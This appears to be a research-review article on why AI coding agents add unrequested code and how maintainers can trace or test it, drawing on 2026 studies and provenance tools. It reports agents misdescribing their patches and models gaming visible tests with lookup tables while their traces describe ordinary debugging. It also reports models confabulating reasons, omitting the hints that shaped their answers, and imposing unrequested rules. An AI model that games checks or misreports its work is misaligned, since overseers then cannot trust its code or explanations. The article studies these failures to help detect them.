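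In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) compared descriptions with code in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. One of their measures uses a language model called CodeBERT to convert the description and the code into lists of numbers, then calculates how similar the lists are. The average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people, out of a maximum of 1. Agents also scored slightly higher on the other three measures, so by these measures their descriptions matched the code at least as well as human ones.

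The scores are hard to interpret because a model of this kind may rate almost any description of code as similar to almost any code, and Ogenrwot and Businge didn't score mismatched pairs for comparison. In the other study of these descriptions, a similar technique with a different model found 79% of the mismatches that people had identified, but only about 8% of the descriptions it flagged were real mismatches.

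That study is by Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. The second part measures whether the patch contains the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests, and the third whether the wording fits the type of task. A total below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch, and 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below that. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The true share may be higher, because the score flagged only 55% of the mismatches in a sample of 600 that two of the researchers checked by hand.

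The researchers also classified 432 descriptions that matched the code only partly or not at all:

| Kind of mismatch | Share |
|---|---|
| Claims changes that the patch does not contain | 45.4% |
| Leaves out significant changes | 22.0% |
| Consists of generic or unfinished text | 18.8% |

The first group probably includes many agents that announced their work and never finished it, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the patch isn't empty. The second group is more relevant to unexplained code. If an agent adds a filter but doesn't mention it in the description, the maintainer lacks the most convenient record of the change from the start.

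The two studies are compatible because Ogenrwot and Businge looked only at merged pull requests. Projects merged just 28.3% of pull requests with seriously mismatched descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the rest, so this sample excludes many of the worst descriptions.

Both studies measure whether a description matches what changed. A sentence such as "Replaces slashes with underscores in header values" would score well on either measure without giving a reason for the change. The results suggest that models are good at the first of the three questions, at least soon after doing the work, but they provide no evidence about the third.

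### Turning an explanation into a test

An explanation is more useful as a hypothesis than as testimony. If it is true, something else should usually be true as well, and the maintainer can check that without relying on the model. For the slash replacement, some possible explanations and checks are:

| Explanation from the model | What should also be true | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The request called for it | The request mentions slashes, paths or file names | Read the saved request |
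| The value becomes a file name | Some caller puts it in a Content-Disposition header | Search the program for callers |
| It follows the project's existing code | An older function makes the same replacement, and the agent read it | Search the earlier version and the record of opened files |
| It is a common precaution | The model often adds it in an empty project too | Generate the function many times without the project's files |

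A useful prediction is one that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. In terms of odds:

odds after the check = odds before × P(result if the explanation is true) / P(result if it is false)

Suppose a maintainer gives even odds to the claim that the model followed existing code. If the claim is true, an older function with the same replacement must exist. If it is false, such a function might still exist in, say, one project in five. Finding one multiplies the odds by 1/0.2 = 5, from 1:1 to 5:1, and finding none refutes the claim. The explanation "it keeps slashes out of the header" implies only that the output has no slashes. This is true whatever caused the model to write the line, so confirming that the output has no slashes leaves the odds unchanged.

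Finding the older function shows only that the model could have copied it. For stronger evidence, the maintainer can restore the original request and files, generate the new function 20 times, then remove the older function and generate the new one another 20 times. If the replacement appears in 16 of the first 20 programs and 2 of the second 20, the older function probably influenced the model. If it appears in 16 and 15, the model would most likely have added the replacement anyway.

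Rerunning the model to find out why it wrote a line requires the same model, the same settings and a saved copy of the context, which few projects keep. Reruns also show what tends to produce the line, which may not be what produced it in the original run. This is rarely worth the effort for a single line, but it could be for a recurring pattern.

A maintainer who only has to decide whether to delete the line can usually check whether it is useful and ignore why the model wrote it. If a caller uses the value as a file name, the replacement may be worth keeping even if the model wrote it out of habit. If no caller does, and there is no other reason for it in the request or the receiving program, even a correct account of where the model copied it from doesn't justify keeping it.

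## What experiments show about models' knowledge of their own outputs

Checking a model's explanation of its own output requires knowing the true cause, which a maintainer looking at a puzzling line of code doesn't know. Researchers therefore introduce a cause themselves, by putting a word into the model's answer, altering its activations or adding a hint to the request, and then ask the model about the result. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on an unrequested function in a large patch. The closest experiments mostly involve single words, short answers or small models.

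### Disowning a word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can recognise a prefill, meaning text that someone else has put in their answer. The procedure had four steps:

1. Show the model a neutral sentence and ask which word comes to mind.
2. Fill in the answer with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread".
3. Ask, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"
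4. Have another model judge whether the reply disowns the word.

The models usually replied that "bread" was an accident. That is correct, but it takes no self-knowledge, because anyone reading the conversation can see that the word is an odd response to a sentence about a crooked painting.

Lindsey therefore changed the model's internal state and left the text alone. To represent a word as a list of numbers, Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

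v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

Lindsey then added these numbers to the activations for the neutral sentence, which comes before the prefilled word. When the added numbers represented "bread", Claude Opus 4.1 more often replied that it had meant to say that word.

| Condition | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No implant | Normal behaviour | The model usually disowns the word |
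| Same word, implanted before the prefill | Whether the earlier state matters | The model disowns the word less often |
| Random other word, implanted before the prefill | Whether any disturbance would do | The matching word has a larger effect |
| Same word, implanted after the prefill | Whether the timing matters | No similar effect |

Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, to rule out the possibility that the implant had simply overwritten it. The effect was strongest in layers slightly past the middle of the model, and in Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine Claude models in the study. Lindsey plotted the rates without stating them and used only one wording of the question, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of how often it would occur elsewhere.

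In a related test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might implant a thought, implanted one, and asked whether the model noticed anything. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an implant.

The prefill result suggests that the model's answer depended partly on what it had computed before the word appeared. Its explanations were much worse. In two examples, Lindsey had typed the word, but the model made up a reason for having produced it. Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own and invented a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind, then backed away from the reason because it was so strange. In the other example, the invented reason was plausible enough that the model asserted it confidently.

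When a maintainer asks a model whether it meant a line of code to replace the slashes, the answer may reflect the model's earlier state. The model may still invent a reason if asked why it replaced them, even when its first answer is right.

When asked whether it wrote a word, the model seems to compare the word with what it had expected to write, rather than check who wrote it. In the invented example of the date parser, the model wrote the parameter `strict`, which had only a 3% chance, but its earlier state favoured something else, so it might deny writing it. The model might also accept a very common line that a person inserted, such as a check that a file exists, as its own. Nobody has tested either case.

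### What an acceptance is worth

Prefills longer than one word are closer to a line of code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a study that used questions on which a model consistently preferred one of two options, and prefilled text in which the model appeared to prefer the other. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these prefills and never reported one that wasn't there.

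A denial was therefore strong evidence of tampering in this study, while an acceptance meant little. Suppose that somebody has tampered with half of the answers and that the model detects a share d of those. Among the answers it accepts as its own, the share that somebody tampered with is:

P(tampered | accepted) = (1 − d) / (2 − d)

If d is 35%, this is 0.65/1.65, or about 39%. If d is 9%, it is about 48%, barely below the 50% one would assume without asking.

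The wording of the question also affected detection. The standard question in the full paper, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), mentions prefilling and asks for a yes or no. Asking more plainly whether the model had written every word of its earlier turns led to fewer detections in every condition. A maintainer who asks "Why did you add this?" gives no hint that the line might have come from elsewhere, so detection could well be even lower. But the prefills in the experiment contradicted a stable preference, and it isn't clear that models have comparable preferences about slashes.

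### How a model compares an answer with its plan

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared open-ended and specific requests in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, using eight pairs of requests. In one pair, the open-ended request was to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and the specific request was to describe haggis. The model tended to settle on a single topic for each open-ended request. Across 50 attempts at each one, its topics varied much less than those of the version without assistant training.

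The researchers then told the model to answer a request and report whether somebody had prefilled the start of its answer. When they prefilled "Haggis is" after the open request, the model usually reported a prefill.

While a model writes, the software stores the numbers that later tokens use to consult earlier ones. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the stored numbers for the open request with those for the specific one. They could do this after the model had finished its answer, so that neither the answer nor its activations changed, and still reverse the model's verdict:

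| Case | Verdict before the swap | Verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose its own topic | Correctly reports no prefill | Wrongly reports a prefill, in all eight topics for at least one timing of the swap |
| The researchers prefilled a topic | Correctly reports a prefill, with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 in five topics | Probability below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the other |

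The second row covers only five topics because short prefills did not reliably trigger detection in the other three. The swaps are still good evidence that this model compares its answer with something stored alongside the request, and only when it has to report. They also show that it can disown text it wrote if the stored request changes. That could matter after a long coding session is compacted, because the model would then have to compare its code with a summary of the request, though this too is untested.

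Models also react to their own text without being asked about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain a model is about the next token with its entropy, where p is the probability of each possible token:

H = −Σ p log p

Each of five large models was less uncertain when continuing its own text than when continuing another model's. This automatic recognition does not seem to produce the model's stated verdict on who wrote the text. Transferring only the part of the swap that represents surprise and uncertainty left the verdict unchanged, while transferring the rest reversed it. A model may therefore process an inserted line differently from its own and still fail to report the difference.

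The requests in this study were much simpler than programming tasks. In a coding session, the model's own text alternates with files and error messages, and Asvin G. and Lindsey say they don't know how recognition works there.

### Noticing a disturbance without knowing its source

Other researchers doubt that experiments with implanted thoughts show any self-knowledge. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the yes-or-no version with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. At the strongest setting, the model appeared to detect 97.3% of the implants, after they adjusted for its usual tendency to answer "no".

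A further test used the same implants with unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The implants again pushed the model towards "yes", by 3.22 on the scale it uses to score possible tokens, compared with 3.19 for the question about implants. The two effects matched almost perfectly across all 40 settings. The implants made the model more likely to answer "yes" to whatever it was asked, so it had not detected anything.

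This objection is decisive for Llama-3.1-8B but weaker for Claude. When Lindsey ran the same kind of control on Opus 4.1, the implants did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often. If the implants in the prefill experiment had only pushed the model towards agreement, implanting a random word should have had the same effect.

Hahami and colleagues found a more limited ability. They altered a model's internal processing of one of ten sentences and asked it which one. Because this isn't a yes-or-no question, a general push towards "yes" can't explain correct answers. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only when the change was in an early layer.

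Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show why even this may not amount to much. They used a similar test with nine sentences on OLMo 3 32B, whose developers published versions from throughout its training. A simple classifier read the model's activations and tried to find the altered sentence:

| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
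|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier reached 37.2% even before training, when the model's parameters were still random. The change evidently leaves a trace so obvious that finding it requires no general ability to inspect one's own computation. The early version of the model had the opposite problem because it contained the information but couldn't report it. The reason for a line of code, if there is one, is unlikely to leave as obvious a trace as a deliberately strong implant does.

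Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. A model's report about itself must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone. The model must also represent something about those states, and not merely be affected by them. Some published tests fail the first condition. In one, models predicted labels that researchers calculated from the models' own activations, but classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better.

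Implanted thoughts meet the first condition. To test the second, Singh and colleagues implanted a concept in some trials and in others only wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an implant in both cases. When the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a third possible answer, the models still couldn't distinguish the two. They may have detected something unusual, but they couldn't identify its source.

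This criticism applies less to the prefill experiment. A general detector of unusual states would not explain why an additional disturbance made Opus 4.1 more likely to accept a prefilled word. However, a simple comparison between the word and the model's earlier prediction would explain it, and Lindsey acknowledges that the study doesn't directly demonstrate that the model represents its own states.

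Newer studies provide some evidence that models do have self-knowledge. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected implanted concepts at moderate rates and made no false reports across diverse prompts. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have some privileged access to their own tendencies, though the ability doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks.

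Maintainers don't need to decide whether any of this counts as introspection, since a mechanical comparison would also be useful if it were reliable. The confusion about sources matters more in practice. A model might detect that a slash replacement was unusual but be unable to determine whether it came from a file, the request or a random draw.

### Whether explanations name what mattered

To test models' verbal explanations of their answers, researchers more often change the prompt than the model's activations. In a 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues added hints and other biasing features to prompts. These features changed the models' answers, but the explanations often didn't mention them.

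*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train models to explain their own answers more faithfully. In one example, the researchers ask a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If they add the word "secretly" and the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation shouldn't cite the word as a reason.

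They record two facts for each pair of requests. I is 1 if the added text changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the explanation mentions the text. The score is the correlation between them over many pairs:

score = Corr(I, M)

Suppose the added text changed the answer in 50 of 100 pairs. If the explanation mentions the text in 40 of those 50 pairs and in 10 of the other 50, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model that always or never mentions the added text scores 0.

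Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B scored close to zero before training. After reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement between I and M, they scored 0.536 and 0.404 with random added words, and 0.664 and 0.607 with added opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A. Developers can therefore train faithful disclosure, at least for short answers.

In the same study, the researchers also trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether the added text had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but when asked to explain the answer, they still tended to give generic explanations that left the text out. A model may therefore be able to identify an influence when asked about it directly, yet omit it from an open explanation. If a maintainer already suspects that an older function in the project affected a line, "Did the older function affect this line?"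 might be a better question than "Why is this line here?"

The training did not carry over well to other kinds of influence. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.178 on added opinions after training on random words. Training on opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. The scores may also be too high, because the researchers used the original models to determine which texts mattered and did not repeat this step as training changed the models. Some of the gain could therefore come from changes in the models' decisions.

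Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out a more basic problem with such tests, which is that a model's answer can change when a comma is removed or when the same request is run again. Cheah and colleagues turned off random sampling, which deals with variation between runs but not with sensitivity to small edits. If adding "secretly" changed the answer only because any extra word would have, the test would count an explanation about secrecy as faithful even though it was wrong. For code, repeated runs with and without the suspected influence would reduce this problem.

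### Lookup tables and ordinary debugging

A model writes its reasoning trace before the code, so the trace might seem safer to trust than a later explanation. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tested this in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* with small Gemma 3 models that learned to repair faulty programs. The models could see some of the tests and were rewarded only for passing those.

A model can pass visible tests by writing a lookup table of the expected answers instead of code that calculates them. Suppose a function should square a number and the tests check only 3 and 5. A program that returns 9 for 3 and 25 for 5 passes, although it can't square 4.

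During training, the pass rate on the visible tests rose to nearly 100%, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32%. Lookup tables became more common, but with standard training the traces almost never mentioned them. A trace could describe an ordinary search for the bug even when the resulting program only listed the expected outputs.

Jia and colleagues describe a faithful process as a path from the prompt P through the trace C to the answer A. If the trace contains everything in the prompt that affected the answer, then knowing the prompt as well should tell a reader nothing more about the answer:

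I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

Here I stands for mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another. A lookup table with an ordinary debugging trace violates this condition because the listed values come straight from the tests in the prompt, and the trace gives no sign of them.

The researchers also changed the training. In the most consistent method, only the trace's tokens could directly affect the updates to the model's parameters. The traces then revealed lookup tables much more often, which makes such code easier to find, but the models kept using the tables.

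A lookup table is an atypical case of hallucinated functionality, because anyone who knows about the reward can see why the model wrote it and what it is for. Training also pushed these small models hard towards a shortcut. The count of disclosures relied on finding lookup code in the trace, so it could miss a plan written in words. Still, the experiment shows that a sensible trace is weak evidence about why the model wrote the subsequent code the way it did.

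Larger models without this training can also fail to disclose what influenced their answers. Jia and colleagues added hints to difficult science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, but a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so only 54.3% of the time.

### Checks that the reasoning never mentioned

*Decalage* (2026) comes closer to ordinary additions. It compares small models' reasoning with about 4,000 functions they then wrote, and uses typical wording to detect whether each function contains a check. The table gives the share of functions with one:

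| Request | Reasoning mentions a check | Reasoning doesn't mention a check |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 33.5% | 12.9% |
| Asks for secure code | 49.9% | 16.7% |

Reasoning about a check made the code more likely to include one, but even with the request for secure code, half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check did not include it.

A maintainer starts from the code and wants to know how often the reasoning didn't mention a check that the code contains. The share of functions with a check was 22.9% with the plain request and 39.2% with the request for secure code. Together with the table, these totals imply that, among functions with a check, the reasoning had not mentioned one for about 29% with the plain request and about 14% with the request for secure code.

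Those checks may still have a purpose, which may be obvious from the code, and matching words is a crude way to find either a check or a mention of one. But judging by the figures, a saved trace would often not mention a particular precaution, at least with small models.

Even if a trace mentions the code, the model may have made its decision before writing the trace. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could read a model's final answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed those activations towards a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented facts to support it. These questions had short answers, whereas a long program leaves more room for decisions along the way, so its trace may have more influence on the result.

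A model can make a correct claim about code and still explain the code wrongly. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) trained a model to make structured claims about programs and also describe them in prose. For a sorting program, the model correctly gave the running time as proportional to the square of the list's length, then wrote that the program adds up a list in a single pass. The training had rewarded accurate internal representations of the claims, but not prose that matched them. The model had not written the program, so the example concerns how it reads code rather than whether it remembers its reasons for writing code.

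### What a direct test could look like

Researchers could combine these methods to test an agent's explanations of code that nobody requested. They could rerun the agent with and without an older function that replaces slashes, to see whether that function usually causes the agent to replace slashes in new code. They could then ask the agent why it included the line that replaces slashes, and count how often it named the older function. In some sessions, they could insert the line themselves and see whether the agent denied writing it.

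A second model would need to read the same records and answer the same questions as the agent. If it did equally well, the agent's correct answers would show only that the records were informative, and a maintainer could ask any capable model instead.

Experiments should also vary the length of the patch. *Looking Inward* (2024) found evidence that models know some facts about their own behaviour, but the models had difficulty predicting it on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. Those models were older and were predicting what they would do. Explaining one line among several hundred after writing the code could be easier, because the model can read the code, or harder, because the line may depend on many earlier ones.

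## Recording the reason when the code is written

Maintainers can't rely on a model to explain a line months later, so the obvious alternative is to save the evidence that existed when the model wrote it. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) uses the term "intent debt" for the lack of a record of the goals, constraints and reasons that should guide how a program develops. By week eight of Storey's entrepreneurship course, one team of students could hardly change its product without breaking something. The students blamed messy code at first, but it turned out that none of them could explain certain design decisions, and nobody had written the reasons down.

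Storey argues that the best time to record intent is when someone makes the decision, because recovering it later can be difficult or impossible, whereas a team can clean up messy code at any time. Storey argues from experience and notes that some practitioners disagree. They think it doesn't matter how the code came about and people can reconstruct whatever they need to know. That may be true where the purpose is visible in the code. For the slash replacement in `toHeaderValue`, a reader can reconstruct only the file-name explanation and can't confirm it from the code.

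### Linking lines to conversations

Albu, Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Tracybot*, present an open-source tool that saves the conversation behind each line an agent writes. It works with three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode), the editor VS Code, and Git, the system most programmers use to store a project's history. That history consists of commits, which are saved sets of changes. Tracybot runs in the background and does the following:

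1. **Group the prompts.** Programmers often discuss a change over several messages and end with something like "Go with the first option". Tracybot stores that final instruction (the build prompt) together with the earlier planning prompts, the agent's replies and the resulting edit. The researchers call this bundle a Tasklet.
2. **Take snapshots.** It saves the files just before and just after the agent edits them, so that the difference contains only the agent's work. The snapshots stay out of the project's normal history.
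3. **Attach them to the commit.** When the programmer commits the change, Tracybot keeps the snapshots of the committed files and links them to the commit with a Git note, a short text that doesn't alter the commit itself.
4. **Follow the lines.** If the programmer later amends or rearranges commits, the tool moves the notes. It also compares the old and new versions of each edited block, and if their similarity score is above 0.75, it still attributes the block to the agent.

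A maintainer can then click a line and read the Tasklet that produced it, along with any earlier Tasklets that changed the same line.

Tracybot partly guesses how to group prompts. OpenCode has separate modes for planning and building, but for the other two agents Tracybot treats up to five earlier prompts that changed no files as planning. If the programmer mentioned file names six prompts earlier, the Tasklet would omit the reason for the slash replacement. The link can also break when code is rewritten. The programmer at Entropic Thoughts rewrote much of `toHeaderValue` but kept the slash replacement. If the new version of that block scored below 0.75, Tracybot would attribute the replacement to a person, and a later maintainer would have even less reason to question it.

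Tracybot can also turn a Tasklet into a decision record, a short document that states what a team decided and why. It fills in the prompts, the options the agent offered and the one the programmer chose. It leaves the programmer to write the reasons, which is sensible because a model could make up plausible ones.

### What the other tools store

Git AI, which is now part of OpenAI, also uses Git notes, but it links each range of lines to a whole agent session and stores the session elsewhere. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar feature called Cursor Blame, which is available only on the Enterprise plan and is off by default. Albu and colleagues also describe PromptTrace, an extension for VS Code.

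| Tool | Each line leads to | What the editor shows |
|---|---|---|
| Git AI | An agent session | A summary of the prompts |
| Cursor Blame | An agent session | A brief summary of the conversation |
| PromptTrace | A single prompt | The prompt and the edit it produced |
| Tracybot | A Tasklet | Full prompts and replies, and earlier Tasklets for the line |

Albu and colleagues argue that a session may cover many unrelated tasks and that a single prompt may contain only "go ahead". They also object that summaries leave out the options the programmer rejected. The contrast with Git AI is smaller than it appears in the table, because Git AI also has a command that prints the full prompts behind a range of lines.

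Records of this kind are becoming easier to get. Since March 2026, every commit by GitHub's cloud-based Copilot coding agent has included a permanent link to the full session log (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). *Agent Trace* is an open format for recording which model and conversation contributed to which lines of code, so that different tools can read the same record.

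Cunniffe, in *Ask the Agent*, shows what a stored session can add. Git AI sends error reports to a service called Sentry, and Cunniffe asked an agent why the code didn't use Sentry's official library. Given only the code, the agent gave four sensible reasons, including the library's size and the need to send reports to two places. When it had the original session, it said the library could add two or three seconds to every Git command, and it quoted the developer's emphatic objection to that delay. The session also confirmed the need for two destinations, so the first answer was partly right, but it missed the developer's main concern. This is one example, chosen by a developer of Git AI.

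The evidence for Tracybot is also thin. Albu and colleagues demonstrated an early version to a focus group of five practitioners and two students, then surveyed 24 people about a later one. Twenty-one of them rated the Tasklet at least 4 out of 6 as a clear way to represent a developer's intent, and 17 rated the interface at least 4 for intuitiveness. In four of five scenarios, more than 83% agreed with the tool's decision about who had written the code. But the survey participants judged screenshots instead of using the tool, and 19 of them had at most two years of professional experience. Nobody has yet measured whether Tracybot helps a maintainer find out why a line exists.

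### Recording failures or settling decisions first

*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) saves test failures instead of conversations. A coding model writes a program, a model writes tests for it, and the coding model revises whatever fails. For each revised piece of code, TraceCoder stores the failed test, its error text, the repair round and the model's explanation.

On small programming tasks, 21% of the pieces had such a record with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 30% had one when Grok-3-beta wrote the code and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the tests. An extra feature that breaks no test has no record, so it is risky to conclude, as Alssadi and colleagues do, that a missing record means the model got the code right the first time. If the slash replacement was in the model's first draft, TraceCoder would probably store nothing about it.

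A recorded reason may itself need to be justified. In one example, a program that prints Fibonacci numbers checks for negative input, and the record links this check to a test that expects an error message. But a model wrote that test too, and some of the generated tests were wrong.

A second example concerns a calculator that used Python's `eval()`, which runs any text as code. The repairing model introduced its own rule against `eval()` and replaced it with a 32-line parser. TraceCoder linked all 32 lines to a failed test of operator precedence, although the ban on `eval()` explains them better. (The researchers call their examples illustrative, and this one can't be exact, since `eval()` handles precedence correctly.)

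*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to settle the reasons for code before an agent writes it. The programmer states a goal, then answers yes-or-no questions from Aporia, which come with arguments for each answer and links to relevant code. For a system that manages papers submitted to a conference, one question might be whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors. Aporia saves the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank and writes a set of tests for each answer. The agent then implements the feature and runs those tests.

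In the study, 14 programmers each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Afterwards, without looking at the code, the programmers described the rules their programs followed, and the researchers compared these descriptions with what the programs did.

| Average result | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Described rules that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% |
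| Rules in the code that the participant didn't mention | 1.71 | 2.57 |

The first difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). One participant believed that unrelated users could see nothing, when in fact anyone could open the PDF of a paper. The second row is closer to hallucinated functionality, because it counts behaviour that the programmer didn't describe, such as sorting reviewers alphabetically. The difference in that row could be due to chance (p = 0.124), so the study doesn't establish that asking questions reduces such behaviour.

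A recorded decision can also be made with little thought. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and also told Aporia to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although the system stored no such information. Most participants said that they didn't always engage with the tests. Because Aporia turns every decision into tests, it can't record a preference that has no testable effect, such as a wish for simple code.

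### When the record contains no reason

Suppose Tracybot had been running when the model wrote `toHeaderValue`, and the Tasklet contained a request for a safe header value and a reply that the function "sanitises the input". The maintainer would know the date, the request and the model, but not what the slash replacement is for.

The silence is useful evidence all the same. Let R be the probability that the programmer had a reason for wanting the replacement, and m the chance that the record would mention such a reason. If the record mentions none, the probability falls to:

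P(reason | no mention) = R(1 − m) / (1 − Rm)

If R is 50% and a full conversation would mention the reason 80% of the time, the result is 17%. If the maintainer has only a summary that would mention it 40% of the time, the result is 38%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a full record is more useful than a summary even when neither mentions the reason.

Records without a traceable source may be common. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) examined 24,957 edits from Claude Code sessions and looked for the origin of what the agent wrote. In 11.6% of the edits, something in the code had first appeared in the output of a program the agent ran, and in another 31.4%, in a file the agent read. The study attributes the other 57.0% to knowledge the model already had. These edits can still have an obvious purpose, but no earlier file or program output in the session explains them.

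If the agent recorded a reason, the maintainer still has to check it, because reasoning traces can leave out what influenced the code. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) distinguishes an agent's messages, which contain its assumptions and claims, from the results returned by its tools, which show what happened. For example, if the agent wrote that a caller uses the value as a file name, a search result listing that caller is much better evidence than the agent's message.

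Software that searches the record can reintroduce confabulation. The instructions for Git AI's question-answering feature, published as skills.sh's *Ask Skill*, tell a model to find the original conversation and answer as the author, using phrases such as "I wrote this because...". If the model finds no conversation, it must say so and drop the first person. The instructions don't cover a conversation that exists but gives no reason, so a model that follows them may present a guess about the slash replacement as a memory. *AfterVibe* (2026) extracts specifications from the conversation and the code change after the work is done, which could make a long record easier to use. It has the same problem, because the reasons it extracts are only as reliable as the conversation.

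### Storage, privacy and attention

Text takes little space to store. TraceCoder's databases averaged about 50 kilobytes per program, although with Gemini 2.0 Flash the history took up more than five times as much space as the code.

Privacy is a more serious problem. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding sessions and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records across 16 of them. Only 208 were high-confidence matches, but one leaked key can be enough to cause harm. The paper's own system stores no prompts, replies or reasoning, takes up a fifth of the space, and contained none of the suspected credentials. It can show which file an agent changed and whether a test followed, but it can't preserve a reason expressed in words. Git AI does save sessions, but scans and redacts them first. Some of Tracybot's survey participants also worried that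 companies could use the records to monitor their developers.

The main limit on these records may be how much developers have time to read. Cunniffe counts 6,314 prompts behind the Git AI project alone. Reading them at one a minute would take 105 hours, so a record without links to individual lines is of little use. Participants in Kasibatla and colleagues' study often returned to the short Decision Bank but seldom read the longer tests, and the researchers conclude that developers will ignore records they can't take in at a glance. For most lines, the best compromise is probably a one-sentence comment written with the code, with the full conversation available if needed.

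### Deciding whether to keep the code

A maintainer with an unexplained line can work through four steps:

1. **Look for a requirement.** Search the original request, the specification, old bug reports and the code that uses the result. If a requirement covers the behaviour, keep the line and add a reference to it.
2. **Look for a recorded reason.** Read the conversation behind the line. Something the programmer asked for is strong evidence, while the agent's own explanation is a hypothesis to check.
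3. **Write a test that fails without the line.** The test should describe a result that somebody cares about.
4. **Keep or remove the line, and record the decision.** If it stays, save the test and the reason with it. If it goes, remove it in a separate commit so that anyone can easily restore it.

The third step is easy to do badly, because a test that expects `a_b` for `a/b` only restates what the line does. A better test sends the header to the program that receives it and checks that a value such as `../../settings` can't place a file outside the download folder. If that test fails without the replacement, the maintainer has found a purpose for the replacement. If it passes with or without it, the file-name explanation doesn't apply to this program.

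A person should decide what the test expects. *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance* (2026) warns that tests from the same workflow as the code may repeat the agent's assumptions instead of challenging them. After removing the replacement, it also helps to add a test that expects `a%2Fb`. A model that added the replacement out of habit may do so again the next time it edits the function, and this test would then fail.

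The procedure is weakest for safeguards against rare events, because the maintainer may find no requirement or recorded reason and may not think of the one input that matters. Existing tests offer little protection, since more than half of the code that Goel and colleagues removed by automatic pruning was needed. Following G. K. Chesterton's 1929 advice not to remove a fence before finding out why somebody put it up would keep every line of hallucinated functionality forever, because there may be no reason to find.

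A rough comparison of costs is more practical. If p is the probability that the line prevents a real failure, L the cost of that failure and c the cost of keeping the line, removal makes sense when:

p × L < c

If the slash replacement has a 5% chance of preventing a failure that would take 200 hours to repair, the expected loss from removing it is 10 hours. The line should stay if keeping it would waste only two hours through confusion over the years. But if it also corrupts dates and folder paths that customers need, keeping it could easily waste more than 10 hours, and it should go. The filter in the lint rule is a simpler case because it was hiding results that the designer had asked to see.

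When the estimate is too uncertain, the maintainer can leave the line in place and log every input for which it changes the output. If n typical inputs produce no difference, the line probably changes the output for fewer than 3/n of such inputs, because a higher rate would have produced at least one difference 95% of the time. After 10,000 headers without a slash, for example, the rate is probably below 0.03%. This method only measures the risk from accidental inputs, since an attacker can send the first dangerous value after the line is deleted. Before deleting a line that might be a security check, the maintainer should ask someone who knows how the receiving program handles file names.
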